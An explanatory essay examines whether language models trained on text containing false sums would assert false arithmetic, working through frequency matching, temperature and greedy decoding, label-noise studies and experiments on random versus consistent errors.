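# Would a language model trained on text with errors assert false arithmetic?

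## The argument that errors in the text become errors in the answers

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text. Its makers give it a very large body of writing, the training corpus, and adjust it until it predicts that writing well. People wrote most of the text, and they make mistakes, so some of it is wrong. If a few of the pages contain the line "2 + 2 = 5", will a model trained on them print that too, and if so, how often?

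A common argument gives a definite answer. It has four premises:

1. A model reproduces the frequencies of its training corpus.
2. The corpus contains some share of false sums.
3. What the model prints is what it asserts.
4. A person who learned from the same text would notice the mistakes and correct them.

According to this argument, a language model, unlike a person, gets sums wrong as often as sums are wrong in its training text. If one sum in a hundred in the corpus is false, the model should get about one in a hundred wrong, and more text of the same quality would not help.

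In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in the New York Times in March 2023, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull argued that machine learning systems can learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round, because these systems "trade merely in probabilities that change over time". Human thought, on their account, relies on "possible explanations and error correction". The essay is about language and science, not arithmetic, and it offers examples but no measurements. Still, anyone who accepts its account and knows that some text contains bad arithmetic has most of what they need to conclude that errors in the text become errors in the answers.

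Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, starts from the opposite observation, that models tend to prefer the correct answer to a question even when the documents they learn from contradict each other on it. Krestnikov's experiments with small models only partly support this. The largest of the four main models preferred the correct answer when the mistakes were random, but not when they followed one consistent false rule.

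### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model receives as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The basic task is next-token prediction, in which the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. After "2 + 2 =", a good model assigns nearly all the probability to "4" and spreads the small remainder over all other tokens, including "5".

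To turn those probabilities into an answer, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the token after that. The plainest way to pick is sampling, which means drawing at random so that a token with probability 0.3 comes up three times in ten. (A setting called temperature can tilt the draw towards the likeliest token.)

The walkthrough *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* gives an example of such probabilities. When an older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was completing a figure in metres, it gave 75.29% probability to "611" and 23.68% to "622". The walkthrough's explanation is that some training pages had 1,611 metres and others 1,622, so the model learned both, but this was inferred and not checked against the corpus. It still illustrates the argument, in which a model trained on two answers to the same question gives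 some probability to each.

Sampling can also make a model give different answers to the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

A model that has only learned to predict its corpus is a base model. The assistants most people use have also had post-training, further training that often rewards answers that are correct or that people prefer. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small mathematics model trained on 237 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. The base model then went through several rounds of post-training, some of which used a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. On the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination,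 a hard school competition, the base model got 3.33% of answers right and the post-trained model got 94.01%.

The comparison is imperfect because the finished model writes out long reasoning before it answers, while the 3.33% comes from a test without the marker that opens a stretch of reasoning. But a reward for correct answers does not depend on how often the corpus contained them. So the claim that models copy frequencies applies primarily to base models, and anyone who extends it to a chatbot needs a further argument that post-training preserves those frequencies. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces certain errors that base models pick up from their corpora, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

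### The premises at their strongest

The best reason to believe that a base model copies frequencies (premise 1) is how training penalizes its predictions. For each token, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose "2 + 2 =" appears 100 times in a corpus, followed 99 times by 4 and once by 5. A model that puts 0.01 on 5 and the rest on 4 has an average penalty of 0.056 (using natural logarithms). If it puts only 0.001 on 5, the average rises to 0.070, because the larger penalty in the one case outweighs the slightly smaller penalties in the other 99. With 0.1 on 5, the average is 0.127. The average is lowest at exactly 0.01, the frequency in the corpus, and the penalty does not depend on which answer is true.

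Frequency matching means giving each answer the probability with which it follows the question in the training corpus. Real models only approximate this. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match its corpus perfectly.

Some experiments come close to testing this. For *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), researchers gave four existing models further training on text with two conflicting answers to the same question, then tested 1,000 such conflicts with five templates each. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, gave one answer a mean probability of 0.43 and the other 0.41. In the other three models, the two figures were less than 0.02 apart. Where the text had no conflict, the single answer got between 0.60 and 0.66. On average, then, the models gave the two conflicting answers almost equal probability. The result may not apply to arithmetic, because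 a model can only recall facts like these but might be able to work out a sum.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that frequency also matters in ordinary training on a large corpus. The more often a fact appeared, by the researchers' estimate, the more likely the model was to recall it correctly. This link appeared early in training and grew stronger. The researchers measured correct recall, so the argument also depends on the assumption that models learn frequent falsehoods in the same way.

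Premise 2, that corpora contain errors, is easy to grant. Kalai and colleagues list such errors among the ordinary causes of model error, under the label "garbage in, garbage out". The error rate is harder to estimate. *KisMATH* (2025) took a random sample of 1,000 test problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems, and compared the official answers with those of OpenAI's o3 model. It found 11 wrong official answers and 9 ambiguous questions. This method would miss any mistake that o3 shared with the official answers, so 1.1% is a minimum. People wrote those answers to grade models, and ordinary web text may well have a higher error rate.

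Professionally edited text also contains wrong numbers. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) classifies the mistakes in 234 correction articles that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei ran between January 2020 and December 2023. It counts 79 wrong numbers, 121 wrong words and 30 phrase-level errors. These counts don't give an error rate, because they leave out articles without mistakes and mistakes that nobody caught. A wrong figure in a news story is also usually not a false statement of arithmetic.

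Developers also partly choose the share of errors in the training text. Prignano and colleagues drew random documents from each of their sources, had a language model judge whether each contained a clear logical or mathematical error, and used the estimated error rates to decide which sources to include. The argument would predict different results for their model than for one trained on unfiltered web pages.

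Writers often print "2 + 2 = 5" because it is false. George Orwell used it in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as an example of what a dictatorship could make people believe, and it was a stock example of absurdity long before that. The line still goes into the corpus, and training penalizes the model for failing to predict it just as it would if the writer had made a mistake. But the text around a deliberate falsehood differs from the text around a mistake, and the model also uses that text to make its predictions.

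The argument assumes that printing a number is asserting it (premise 3), but whether the number is an error and whether it is an assertion are separate questions. The premise seems obvious because a user who types a sum takes the number the model prints as the answer. If a model gives "4" a probability of 99% and the random draw lands on "5", the user sees only the 5, with no sign of how unlikely it was. In the birthday example, Kalai and colleagues invited the model not to answer, and they still got three dates. This is a good reason to count the printed number as an error, but it doesn't settle whether the number is also an assertion.

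People (premise 4) can check a sum without consulting any text. A child who reads that 2 + 2 = 5 can put down two pencils, add two more and count them. An adult can redo the sum, notice that the 5 conflicts with everything else on the page, or admit to being unsure. Error correction, as Chomsky and colleagues use the term, gradually rules possibilities out, whereas the training penalty favours keeping some probability on any answer in the corpus. I think this contrast has some merit.

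 It does assume that the person bothers to check, and Chomsky and colleagues themselves allow that people are fallible.

### The error rate of a corpus and the error rate on a question

Even with all four premises, the conclusion is ambiguous, because "as often as its text" can refer to two different rates. The corpus error rate is the share of all statements in the corpus that are false. The error rate on a question is the share of the corpus's answers to that question that are false. The two can differ widely, as an invented corpus of 10,000 sums shows. In it, fifteen writers forgot to carry the one when adding 17 and 25, and wrote 32.

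| Sum | Statements in the corpus | False statements | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 2 + 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| All other sums | 8,980 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole corpus | 10,000 | 16 | 0.16% |

This corpus is very clean by the usual standards, but a model that matches its frequencies would still answer 32 for 17 + 25 three times out of four. The same model would get 2 + 2 wrong once in a thousand tries.

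The model's overall error rate then depends on what people ask. If e(q) is the error rate on question q, and u(q) is the share of users' questions that are q, the overall rate is the sum of u(q) × e(q) over all questions. The corpus error rate is the same sum with u(q) replaced by the share of the corpus's statements that answer q. The two rates are sure to agree only if people ask each question in the same proportion as the corpus answers it, which there is no particular reason to expect. If nobody asks about 17 + 25 or 2 + 2, the model is never wrong. If one user question in ten is 17 + 25 and the rest come from the "all other sums" row, it is wrong 7.5% of the time, about 47 times the corpus error rate.

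The argument works better when it is applied to each question separately instead of to the corpus's overall error rate. In this version, the model answers a question wrongly as often as the corpus does. This is also easier to test, since an experimenter can write a corpus with a known mix of right and wrong answers to every question. Krestnikov used a corpus in which each problem appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. If the model matches these frequencies, the correct solution should get exactly half of the total probability that the model gives to the correct solution and all possible wrong ones.

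However, a model can also make errors that it did not copy from its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under standard training, base models should make some kinds of error even if every statement in the corpus is true, because a model has to guess facts it has seen too rarely to learn. A model can therefore have an error rate well above zero on a question that the text never gets wrong.

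Many sums also never occur in the corpus. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, more than three times the number of tokens Prignano and colleagues trained their model on. Most six-digit additions cannot appear in a corpus of that size, so they have no frequency for a model to match, and premise 1 implies nothing about how the model would answer them.

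## How often a model should be wrong if it copies frequencies

Premise 1 of the argument, that a model reproduces the frequencies of its training corpus, is partly a mathematical claim, and the mathematics mostly supports it. The premise is about the probabilities a model gives to answers, but how many wrong answers a user sees also depends on how the program uses those probabilities to choose an answer. A model that copies its corpus perfectly can therefore be wrong more often than the corpus, just as often, or never.

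### Why the training penalty favours matching

In the earlier example of 99 fours and one five, the average penalty was lowest when the model's probabilities equalled the frequencies in the corpus. This holds for any set of answers. Suppose that after some question the corpus gives answer i with frequency q_i, and the model gives it probability p_i. The average penalty, known as cross-entropy, is

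L(p) = −Σ q_i ln p_i

If the model matches the corpus, so that p = q, the penalty is L(q). Any other choice of p costs this much more:

L(p) − L(q) = −Σ q_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The natural logarithm of a positive number x is never more than x − 1. The sum Σ q_i ln(p_i / q_i) is therefore at most Σ q_i (p_i / q_i − 1), which equals Σ p_i − Σ q_i. The frequencies q_i add up to 1 and the probabilities p_i to no more than 1, so the sum is at most zero. The extra loss is the negative of this sum, so it can't be less than zero. It is zero only if p_i = q_i for every answer, because ln x equals x − 1 only at x = 1.

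Training adds up these penalties over every context in the corpus, where a context is all the text before a token. An ideal model could match the frequencies in each context separately. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) expect this kind of penalty to give good probability estimates in the limit of a large network and infinite data. Real models fall short of this. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, GPT-2 XL assigned a probability of about 0.16 to answers other than the two in the text.

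### Temperature and greedy decoding

If a program samples directly from matched probabilities, it gets a question wrong exactly as often as the corpus does. Temperature changes this. At temperature T, the program replaces each probability p_i with

p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the possible tokens. At T = 1 nothing changes. Lower temperatures widen the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and higher temperatures narrow it. Take a corpus in which "2 + 2 =" leads to "4" 95% of the time, "5" 3% of the time and "22" 2% of the time (some people like the joke). A model that matches it makes "4" about 32 times as likely as "5". At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so "4" becomes about 1,000 times as likely. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

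For the 2 + 2 corpus at T = 0.5, the squares of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 are 0.9025, 0.0009 and 0.0004, which add up to 0.9038. The two wrong answers make up 0.0013 of that total, or about 0.14%. The same model is therefore wrong 5% of the time at T = 1, 0.14% at T = 0.5 and never under greedy decoding. At T = 2 it would be wrong about 24% of the time, far more often than the corpus.

Low temperature helps here because the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose only 40% of the corpus's answers to 2 + 2 are right. If the other 60% is split evenly among six wrong answers, each has 10%, so "4" is still the most common answer and greedy decoding always picks it. If the other 60% is all "5", greedy decoding always picks "5".

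| Answers to 2 + 2 in the corpus | Wrong at T = 1 | Wrong at T = 0.5 | Wrong under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% "4", 3% "5", 2% "22" | 5% | 0.14% | 0% |
| 40% "4", 10% each for six wrong answers | 60% | 27% | 0% |
| 40% "4", 60% "5" | 60% | 69% | 100% |

The last two corpora have the same error rate on the question, so that rate alone doesn't determine how often a model that copies frequencies will be wrong. In the earlier case of 17 + 25, where 15 of the 20 answers were 32, lowering the temperature raises the model's error rate from 75% at T = 1 to 90% at T = 0.5 and 100% under greedy decoding.

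The table assumes that each answer is a single token. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, greedy decoding can miss the most common answer. For example, if 40% of a corpus's answers to 17 + 25 are 42, 30% are 32 and 30% are 35, the first digit is 3 in 60% of cases, so greedy decoding starts with 3 and can no longer reach 42.

Krestnikov points out that if researchers compare the correct answer with only one of several equally common wrong answers, a model that merely copies frequencies will seem to favour the truth.

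### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied the effect of temperature in chess, where skill is fairly easy to measure. They first proved a limit on sampling at T = 1. Suppose that several experts produce the training data, and each is equally likely to have handled any given position. An ideal model's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, and its expected score is the average of their scores. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the model can't outperform the best expert.

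At low temperature this limit no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues proved that if greedy decoding beats the best expert, sampling at any temperature below some threshold does too, and that if greedy decoding doesn't, there is no such threshold. (Their proofs use a slightly different temperature formula, but it also approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls.) Greedy decoding wins, for example, when a single expert knows the best move but sometimes plays a random one instead, or when several experts each play perfectly in some positions and randomly in the rest. In both cases the mistakes are spread over many moves, while the good choices fall on the same few. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, although a move only needs more votes than any other, as "4" had with 40%.

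They then trained small models, with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on games from a collection of about a billion from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. The models received only the moves and results as text, without the board, rules or ratings. Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

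At a temperature of 0.001, where sampling is almost greedy, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a level of about 1500. They were better than any player in their training data, but only at low temperatures.

Zhang and colleagues also analysed 100 games by the 1000 model to see where the improvement came from. Lowering T from 1 to 0.001 increased the model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time instead of 23%. This would make sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but occasionally make blunders that differ from player to player.

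The 1500 model didn't get past a rating of 1500 at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player is not like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. If stronger players share the same weaknesses, a vote among them will keep those weaknesses. As evidence, they show that players' moves in the same position varied less in the 1300 data than in the 1000 data, and least in the 1500 data. But they compared only three datasets, and only positions that came up many times.

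Most positions after about move 15 occur in just one game, so the training data doesn't show which move is most common there. A model has to use what it learned from similar positions, and frequency matching alone doesn't explain how it does that. The result supports the idea that low temperature filters out scattered mistakes, but it doesn't test frequency copying alone.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to the 2 + 2 example. They state that low temperature lets a model beat its experts as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated, which means that one expert's mistake doesn't make the same mistake by another more likely. To test this, they made up a large set of facts about fictional people, places and things. Each simulated expert had a fixed share of these facts right and random false versions of the others, such as the wrong country.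 They then trained GPT-2 on 10 million short paragraphs that stated what the experts believed.

With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, about 80% of the statements in the training text were false, yet the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At T = 1 its accuracy stayed close to 20%. This contradicts the argument's conclusion for greedy decoding and agrees with it for sampling at T = 1. However, Abreu and colleagues chose the errors at random for each expert. They say that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, in which case voting won't remove them.

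They also point out that a model can beat its best expert even at T = 1 if people write more about what they know. Suppose Ann always gets addition right and gets multiplication right half the time, and Bob is the other way round. On an even mix of questions, each is right 75% of the time. But if Ann writes 90% of the additions and Bob writes 90% of the multiplications, 95% of the text is right, and a model that copies it will be right equally often. This doesn't contradict the limit that Zhang and colleagues proved, because they assumed that each expert is equally likely to have dealt with any position. Still, how often people make mistakes can be a poor guide to how often their writing is wrong.

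### A language model trained on half-random tokens

In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on much noisier text. They used OpenWebText, a collection of about 9 billion tokens of web text. In the noisiest run, they replaced half of the tokens that the model had to predict with random tokens from its vocabulary of 50,257. The average penalty on clean test text (the negative log-likelihood) rose from 2.87 to 3.59. They call this increase modest and such models "remarkably resilient".

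Peng and Jin corrupted only the token to be predicted and left the text before it clean. They also trained the noisy model for longer, so that it saw as much correct text as the clean model did. The noisy model therefore had the same opportunity to learn what normally comes next, but half the tokens it was trained to predict were random.

What would a model that copies frequencies do? The following is a calculation from Peng and Jin's figures and not one that they make themselves. Suppose that an ideal model gives the correct next token probability p when it learns from clean text. If a share e of the targets is random, the model should give that token a probability of (1 − e)p, plus a tiny amount for the chance that a random token happens to be the correct one. Ignoring that tiny amount, the penalty becomes

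−ln((1 − e)p) = −ln p − ln(1 − e)

With e = 0.5, the penalty should rise by −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.69. The measured rise was 0.72, whereas a model that ignored the noise would have had no rise. The model therefore behaved almost as we would expect if it had learned that half of all tokens are random and halved the probability of everything else.

Peng and Jin also trained models for a fixed number of steps, so that noisy tokens took the place of clean ones. The same formula gives a prediction for each level of noise:

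| Share of random targets | Rise predicted by frequency matching | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 23% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 33% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The measured rises are all somewhat higher than predicted, probably in part because these models also saw less correct text. The penalty on the noisy training text gives another check. A model that copies the noise should have a penalty of about 3.5 on the correct tokens and about 11.5 on the random ones, since it gives each random token a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The average of the two is 7.5, and Peng and Jin measured 7.6.

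So "resilient" and "copies the noise" can describe the same result. The model kept what it learned about English, in that the most likely token in the clean text should usually still be the most likely, but it also learned how often the text was wrong. If it matched the frequencies exactly, sampling at T = 1 would produce a random token about half the time, making the text unreadable, while greedy decoding would give the same text as a model that had never seen the noise. These outputs are predictions, because Peng and Jin measured penalties, not generated text.

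Random tokens do much less damage if they are in separate documents. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained a GPT-2 model of the same size on the same collection, but added the noise as stretches of pure gibberish, like the garbled pages that web crawlers sometimes collect. When 20% of the data was gibberish, the penalty on clean text rose by about 1%, or about 0.03 on a penalty of around 2.9. Mixing the same share of random tokens into normal text should raise the penalty by 0.22.

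Their explanation is that gibberish and ordinary text rarely share a context, so a model can learn that gibberish follows gibberish without expecting it after an English sentence. Similarly, if "2 + 2 = 5" mostly appears in discussions of Orwell, a model can learn to expect it there and still give it almost no probability on a page of homework. A model that copies frequencies perfectly could then be more accurate on homework than the corpus is overall. But if the false sums are on pages that look like any other homework, the model can't use context to tell where to expect them.

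### Why some networks ignore wrong labels and others copy them

Two older findings about image classifiers seem to contradict each other on whether networks copy errors. An image classifier is a network that sorts photos into categories, such as cats and dogs. It normally outputs the category with the highest predicted probability, so its choice is already greedy.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each image with a correct label, they added 100 with random labels, and the best network recognized 91% of new digits. The result is less surprising because the correct label was still slightly more common than any wrong one. Some random labels were right by chance, so out of every 101 labels for a digit, about 11 were correct and about 10 went to each of the nine wrong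 digits.

Rolnick and colleagues then made some wrong labels more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. This made little difference until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one. Peng and Jin found something similar with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. When they gave half the photos a random wrong label, a classifier still got 85% of new photos right. When they instead moved half the labels to the next category on the list, so that every mislabelled cat got the same wrong label, accuracy fell to 41%. But with a third of the labels wrong, the two kinds of error gave almost the same accuracy, 89% and 88%. These results fit the rule from the 2 + 2 example, that accuracy depends on whether the truth is the most common answer.

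Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 after giving 20% of the images in each category a fixed wrong label. For example, 20% of the cats were labelled "dog". The trained network called up to 20% of new cats dogs, whereas a network that always gave the most common label would have called them all cats.

Nakkiran and Bansal first reported this effect two years earlier. In one experiment, they varied the share of wrong labels in one category from 0% to 100%. The network's error rate rose roughly in step with that share, whereas a network that chose the most common label would have switched its answer suddenly at 50%. This frequency matching involved no random draw, so lowering the temperature would not stop it.

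The main difference is how closely each network fits individual wrong labels. Kaplun and colleagues studied networks large enough to fit every label in the training data, including the wrong ones. Such a network learns that a particular cat is a "dog" and makes the same mistake with new cats that look like it. A nearest-neighbour classifier does the same, because it gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If 20% of the training cats have the wrong label, about 20% of new cats will be most similar to one of them. When Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training before the network had fitted all the wrong labels, it no longer reproduced them on new images.

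In the main experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, the same image appeared many times with different labels. No network can fit all of those labels, so the best it can do is learn how common each one is. But repetition can't fully explain their results, because they got nearly the same results on a smaller dataset when each noisy label went to a new image. Networks that fit wrong labels closely don't all make the same mistakes. When Kaplun and colleagues took a majority vote among ten of their networks, most of the copied errors disappeared, and accuracy rose from 81% for a single network to 88%.

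Both situations could arise in a language model. A sum such as 2 + 2 appears many times in a large corpus, usually with the right answer, so a model can learn the frequencies and greedy decoding will give the right answer. A longer sum might appear only once, with a wrong answer. If the model memorizes that line, greedy decoding will repeat the mistake, and the model might also make similar mistakes on other sums like it.

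Peng and Jin's experiment with GPT-2 can't show how much of this memorizing to expect. By their figures, the clean model went through the corpus about 33 times, and the noisy model about twice as often. But the random tokens changed on each pass, so the noisy model had no fixed mistakes to memorize, whereas a wrong sum on a real web page is the same each time a model trains on it.

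## Random mistakes and consistent mistakes

A model might not repeat the wrong sums it memorizes from its corpus. This depends largely on whether the errors are random or consistent. Random errors, such as typos, vary unpredictably. Consistent errors follow one rule or repeat one false answer, as when a whole class forgets to carry the one. A model that has learned to add can treat random errors as exceptions, but consistent errors give it a second rule to learn.

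In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) showed how far a network can depart from its training data when the errors are random. They trained small networks on addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97 (so 60 + 50 gives 13). In one set of runs, each network trained on half of all possible pairs of numbers, and 35% of those pairs had a random answer in place of the correct one. Each pair appeared with only one answer, so a network almost never saw the right answer for about a third of its sums.

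Frequency matching predicts a wrong answer to all of those sums. Without special precautions, a network did memorize the wrong answers, although it still got nearly all new sums right. Doshi and colleagues then added weight decay, which keeps shrinking a network's parameters during training and so makes exceptions harder to memorize. With enough weight decay, the network gave the correct answer even to sums it had seen only with a wrong answer. Its answers matched only about 65% of its training data, but it got about 100% of new sums right. With too many errors or too few examples, however, the networks memorized everything and did no better than chance on new sums.

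These networks did one kind of sum and weren't language models. They also always gave the answer they rated most probable, so the experiment can't show how much probability they still gave to wrong answers.

### A test on which frequency matching scores 50%

Krestnikov measured that probability in small language models. The main corpus had 5,000 problems of four types: multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem had a correct and a wrong solution, both written out step by step. Krestnikov trained models of four sizes from scratch on this corpus, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. The largest was smaller than the smallest GPT-2.

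For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error changes a step unpredictably and might give 2x + 11. A consistent error applies the same false rule to every problem of this type. If the rule is to multiply only the first term in the brackets, the answer is 2x + 5.

The program that made the random errors could produce only a limited number of wrong solutions to each problem. Krestnikov listed them all and calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

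share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the listed wrong solutions)

A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50%. The total probability for wrong solutions is the same whether the model puts it all on the one that appeared with this problem or spreads it over the whole list. A higher score would suggest that the model favours correct solutions more than their frequency alone would explain.

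Researchers more often use a pairwise test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one and counts how often the correct one gets more probability. Suppose there are n wrong solutions and a model that matches frequencies can't tell which one to expect. Each gets a probability of 0.5/n, so the correct solution's share against just one of them is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/n) = n / (n + 1)

With ten wrong solutions this is 91%, and the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. The pairwise test therefore exaggerates the effect most when the errors are most varied. After training on random errors, Krestnikov's smallest model preferred the correct solution in 72% of pairs but gave it only 18.6% of the probability.

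### Random errors lose some probability, but not much

Krestnikov also used a second corpus, in which each text gave either a correct or a wrong solution instead of every problem having both. This table gives the correct solution's share when the errors were random:

| Parameters | Main corpus | Second corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% |
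| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% |

On the main corpus, only the largest model favoured the correct solution. The other models' low figures don't show that they favoured falsehood, because a model that can't do the mathematics also spreads its probability over wrong solutions. In a related test with no errors in the corpus, the smallest model gave the correct solution a probability of only 64.1%, while the largest gave it 99.7%. The small models' lack of skill could therefore hide a weak preference for truth.

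If the 59% is accurate, the argument's prediction is slightly too pessimistic. Sampling from these solutions at T = 1 would give a wrong one 41% of the time rather than the predicted 50%.

Krestnikov then increased the number of random errors for each correct solution, using two runs of the 86-million-parameter model and a somewhat looser selection of problems:

| Random errors per correct solution | Share under frequency matching | Measured share |
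|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

In the last row, 80% of the solutions in the corpus are wrong, but they get about 64% of the probability. The gap between the two columns grows from 6 to 16 percentage points. Among solutions of equal length, it grows less, from 7 to 11. Krestnikov concludes only that the preference doesn't shrink as errors become more common.

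These shares have another possible explanation. The measure ignores any probability that a model gives to solutions outside the list, and a model may learn that half of the solutions are wrong without learning which errors the program can make. Suppose it gives 50% to the correct solution, 35% to the listed errors and 15% to errors that never occur. The correct solution's share is then 50/85, or 59%, even though the model gives it the 50% that frequency matching predicts. Krestnikov acknowledges that the share is not the model's total probability for the correct solution, and that the tests on error-free corpora don't rule out a bias in models trained on contradictory ones.

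### A consistent false rule does about as well as the truth

When the wrong solutions followed one consistent rule, the correct solution's share on the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. Length may explain some of this apparent slight preference for the false rule. The false solutions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. On the second corpus, it was almost exactly 50% for the two larger models.

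These models therefore did roughly what frequency matching predicts. They also followed the majority when the balance changed. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule and the rest were correct, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% used the false rule, it preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one wrong solution. However, these percentages count pairs and don't measure how much probability the model gave each solution. In the 60% case, a perfect frequency matcher would give the false solution 60% of the probability on every problem and so prefer it in all pairs, which the smallest model was far from doing.

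The false rules didn't have to agree with each other. In one corpus, additions came out one too high and subtractions two too low. By these rules, 5 + 3 is 9 and 9 − 3 is 4, so adding 3 and then subtracting it turns 5 into 4. The smallest model preferred the correct solution in 49% of pairs, which is no better than chance. Krestnikov also tried adding steps that checked one task against another, and models of three sizes then preferred the correct solution in 60% to 71% of pairs. That could mean a false rule does worse when the text contains checks that expose it, but Krestnikov didn't measure the full share in this test.

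One consistent rule was an exception, in a separate experiment with false rules that used a stored list of constants. When the list had a single constant, the correct solution's share was 55.6% in the largest model and up to 63.0% in smaller ones. Krestnikov doesn't know which feature of the rule caused this, so it would be too strong to conclude that models never favour the correct solution over a consistent error.

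The type of error also affected the models' written solutions. Under greedy decoding, the largest model solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on consistent ones. When errors are random, the correct answer is still the most common one, as the earlier 2 + 2 example showed, so a preference for truth isn't needed to explain the difference.

Neither model solved any of the multi-step arithmetic problems. If the four problem types were equally common in the test, the other three averaged about 70% after training on random errors and 47% after training on consistent ones. The second figure is close to what a tie between the correct rule and the false one would produce. But because the models couldn't write out a correct arithmetic solution, they are a poor guide to how often a capable model would write a false sum.

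### Whether the truth wins because it is easier to compress

Krestnikov designed the experiments to test an explanation based on compression. A compression program can store an event with probability p in −log₂ p bits, so it needs few bits for text that it predicts well. The training penalty is the same quantity in different units, so training a model to predict a corpus also trains it to compress the corpus.

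The minimum description length principle adds the cost of describing the model itself. The best model is the one that minimizes

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the model's description and L(D | M) is the length of the data once the model is known. The rules of arithmetic are short and give the correct answer to any number of problems. Random errors need extra information for each problem. With 16 equally likely wrong answers, this is 4 bits per problem, or 20,000 bits for 5,000 problems. One consistent false rule needs no such information, so it can be as cheap as the truth. The hypothesis is that models favour whichever set of answers is cheaper to describe, and that the truth wins only when the errors are harder to compress.

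*Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* also supports the idea that training is a form of compression. It argues that language models keep only the information in their training data that helps with their objective, and reports that how well a model compresses can predict its scores on many benchmarks. But a model can compress well without favouring the truth, since the text it has to compress also contains common falsehoods.

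The hypothesis predicts that a model will prefer the correct solution more often as the number of false rules grows. If two false rules apply to problems at random, a compressor needs one extra bit per problem to record which rule to use. With ten rules, it needs about 3.3 bits. Results in the first version of the paper seemed to fit this prediction. The smallest model preferred the correct solution in 47% of pairs with one false rule, 78% with two and 88% with ten.

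The full share instead fell, from 47.9% with one rule to 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. More rules had divided the wrong half of the probability among more solutions, so each was easier to beat in a pairwise test. The same problem affected the experiment with stored constants. As the list grew from one constant to 64, the largest model's share against the single wrong solution in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, while its share against all possible errors fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%.

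Krestnikov therefore withdrew three claims from the first version: that the preference for truth grows as the errors get harder to compress, that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that the effect appears at every model size. The difference between random errors and a consistent rule remains. That difference fits the compression hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because Krestnikov never measured how compactly the models stored either set of answers.

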